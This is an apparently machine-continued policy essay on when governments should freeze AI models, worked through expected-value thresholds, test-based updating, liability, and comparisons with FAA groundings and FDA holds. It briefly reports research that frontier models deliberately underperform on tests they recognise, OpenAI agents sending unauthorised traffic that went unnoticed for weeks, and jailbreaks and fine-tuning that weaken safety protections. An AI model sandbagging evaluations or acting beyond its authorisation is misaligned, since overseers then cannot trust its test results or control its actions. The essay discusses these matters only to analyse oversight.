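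No developer can prove that its model has no jailbreaks, so a duty to prove safety is fair only if it means passing tests that the developer knows about. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is "regularly" preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. The public record doesn't clearly support "regularly", but the complaint about criteria fits both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

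Like approval before sale, the threat of liability can make companies careful. Drugs take about twelve years to go from early testing to approval, whereas the FAA authorised the 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) attribute this difference to the greater threat of liability that aircraft makers face for harm after launch. In their model, a company that faces neither regulation nor liability launches at once and never withdraws its product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

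Real companies also worry about their reputation, and Sarepta stopped supplying one group of patients before the FDA asked it to. But the model helps explain why comparisons between industries can mislead. Rasser notes that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, likened a planned review of AI models to FDA drug approval. How strict such a review should be depends partly on whether victims could later sue the developer successfully, which is still unclear for AI.

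Courts rarely settle these questions in time. Judges ruled on the ban on foreign DC-10s two years after it ended, and on the tradipitant hold after more than a year. The executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would bind its members. In the model Lawfare describes, a company could appeal first to the agency supervising the body and then to a federal court. The extra appeal might suit disputes over standards but would be slow for a product already off the market.

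### When a freeze pays

A freeze is worth keeping for another day if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *q* be the chance that the suspected fault is real, *h* the expected daily harm if it is, and *c* the daily cost of the freeze. The freeze pays while

*q* × *h* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / *h*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a real fault would do $200 million of harm a day (*h*) and a freeze would cost $20 million a day (*c*). The threshold for imposing the freeze is then a 10% chance that the fault is real. If officials think the chance is 30%, the expected harm is $60 million a day, three times the cost of the freeze, so they should impose it even though they think the fault probably isn't real. The FAA could reasonably ground the MAX on a suspicion for the same reason.

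Suppose a test passes 90% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 models with a 30% chance of a fault, 300 would be faulty, and 60 of those would pass, along with 630 of the 700 sound models. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 690 chance of being faulty, or about 8.7%. The expected harm falls to about $17 million a day, which is less than the cost of the freeze, so one pass justifies lifting it. If the model fails, the chance of a fault, *q*, rises to about 77%.

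One pass is enough here only if *q* started below a third. If *q* started at 50%, one pass would lower it to about 18%, and a second, independent pass would be needed to bring it below the threshold. The test's quality matters just as much. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. If this let 40% of faulty models pass instead of 20%, a pass would lower *q* from 30% to only 16%, and the freeze should continue.

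Officials can also choose a narrower measure. Suppose limiting the model to vetted users prevents 90% of the harm and costs $8 million a day. After the pass, the limit would still prevent about $16 million of expected harm a day, so it would be worth keeping even though a full freeze would not. The limit would also have been the better choice at 30%, with a net benefit of $46 million a day, compared with $40 million for the full freeze.

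In Henry and colleagues' model, a regulator keeps learning about a product while people use it, and withdrawing it ends the learning. The regulator can therefore have good reason to tolerate somewhat more risk than the daily calculation allows before withdrawing a product permanently. This argument is weaker against a temporary freeze, because officials can continue testing and later reverse their decision.

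### What the calculation leaves out

Because *h* is an average, a fault that causes $200 million of damage every day has the same *h* as one that brings a daily 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster. No developer could compensate the victims of such a disaster, and some of the losses might be permanent, so there is a good case for treating the second fault as worse. But people can imagine a disaster big enough to justify freezing almost any capable model, so officials need evidence for the size of the harm as well as for the fault.

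People also disagree about *h*, often by far more than they disagree about *q*. If *h* were $2 billion a day, a 1% chance of a fault would justify the freeze, but at $25 million a day the chance would have to exceed 80%. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak of Fable 5 existed but argued, in effect, that *h* was close to zero because other models could give the same help. Testing whether the jailbreak worked could not have settled that dispute.

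A test also can't help if the company doesn't know what officials are worried about. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman relays a claim that officials issued the June order because Anthropic had let a South Korean telecoms firm use a powerful model without clearing this with the White House. If that is right, no patch would have resolved their objection.

When officials freeze a model, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool. The officials lose very little unless they decide not to act and a disaster follows, so they have a reason to freeze too readily. Developers have the opposite incentive, because strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Froman counts users outside the United States among those a freeze can hurt, because they could lose access to American models at any time.

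An order can also harm the developer more than it harms everyone else. If customers switch to a rival for two weeks, much of the developer's lost income goes to the rival, and the customers only have to put up with the trouble of switching and any drop in quality.

### No agreed measure of failure

Engineers classify each function of an aircraft's software by how serious its failure would be, and the certification standard DO-178 sets an acceptable probability of failure for it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks any such thresholds, and adds that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is only partly reassuring, because software can meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software MCAS apparently responded to false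 sensor readings as Boeing had designed it to.

Mehta proposes measures for the AI systems that developers use internally, roughly equivalent to the capital ratios that bank supervisors use. One measure multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and the other for how many other systems and users it can affect. Another counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, adjusted for their independence and access. Under his provisional adjustments, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count in full if the testers can see the model's weights and internals, but as 200 hours if they can only send it prompts. Worse scores would automatically bring stronger isolation, more audits and slower deployment.

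This would make a freeze more predictable, but the numbers would be much less reliable than measures of a bank's capital. Mehta presents his measures as estimates and his access weights as placeholders. Supervisors can check whether banks with low capital fail more often, but AI has caused too few disasters for anyone to learn which scores precede them.

The two main studies of FDA-style regulation for AI disagree about where to apply it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that it fits particular applications best, because a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use. Nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose base model might cause, so AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants base models to require approval because that is where risks can most obviously spread,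 though it accepts that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts.

AI Now's objection is convincing against a certificate of general safety. It is weaker against a freeze over one named danger, such as cyberattacks, because testers can look for that ability without listing every other harm. But AI Now also stresses that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and that clear evidence of AI's benefits is lacking. Without that evidence, officials can only guess at *c*.

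### Rivals with the same ability

When the FAA grounds an aircraft, passengers move to other types that do not share the suspected fault, whereas attackers may respond to a government freeze on an AI model by moving to another that is equally useful to them. Close substitutes therefore reduce the harm that a freeze prevents, but they also reduce the disruption to ordinary customers, who can switch too.

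Regulators often lack the evidence to judge this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with existing tools. Where comparisons exist, the differences can be small. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on biological troubleshooting before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and leading DeepSeek and Moonshot models performed comparably.

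Substitutes for a frozen model may arrive more slowly in future. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites anonymous sources as saying that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects gaps of a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A freeze on a leading American model could then keep a new ability scarce for longer.

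Rival developers' models may also have the same fault. Mehta warns that a jailbreak found in one developer's system may work on similar systems before any company's internal review can respond. Freezing only the first model found to be vulnerable would then leave most of the danger in place and punish the developer whose product had been tested hardest.

### Switching off and taking back

Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models on the day of the order. No airline or drug company could withdraw a product so quickly and completely, or restore it so easily. A mistaken freeze of a hosted model can therefore be short, and officials have less reason to demand certainty before a launch. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study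 activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become clearer only after they begin. The release of a hosted model is unusually easy to undo, at least for its developer.

Customers may find it much harder when a model is restricted or withdrawn. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that developers reserve the right in their contracts to do either. It also warns that automated systems can fail rapidly, and that developers may hesitate to act because of financial, legal and reputational risks.

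An instant switch is also of little use until somebody notices the problem. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They also argue that a power to stop a system is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

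Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The closest parallel is Elevidys, a gene therapy that doctors cannot remove after the infusion, but the FDA could still protect future patients by stopping shipments. Open weights can remain dangerous for every user even after the developer changes its mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent them.

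The daily calculation therefore doesn't work for open weights, because each day's decision also affects harm on later days. Suppose again that a faulty model does $200 million of harm a day, and that the world takes a year to build defences. Publishing it would cause $73 billion of harm, whatever officials learned afterwards. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the expected harm is $730 million. A ten-day delay at $20 million a day costs $200 million. If the delay allows a test that catches 80% of faulty models, it prevents about $584 million of expected harm, far more than it costs. For a hosted model with the same daily figures, a 1% chance of a fault was far too low to justify a freeze.

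The harm from published weights can also grow. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can further weaken a model's safety protections by fine-tuning it, or training it on extra data after its release. A test of the original weights could then underestimate *h*, and the developer would have no way to correct the mistake.
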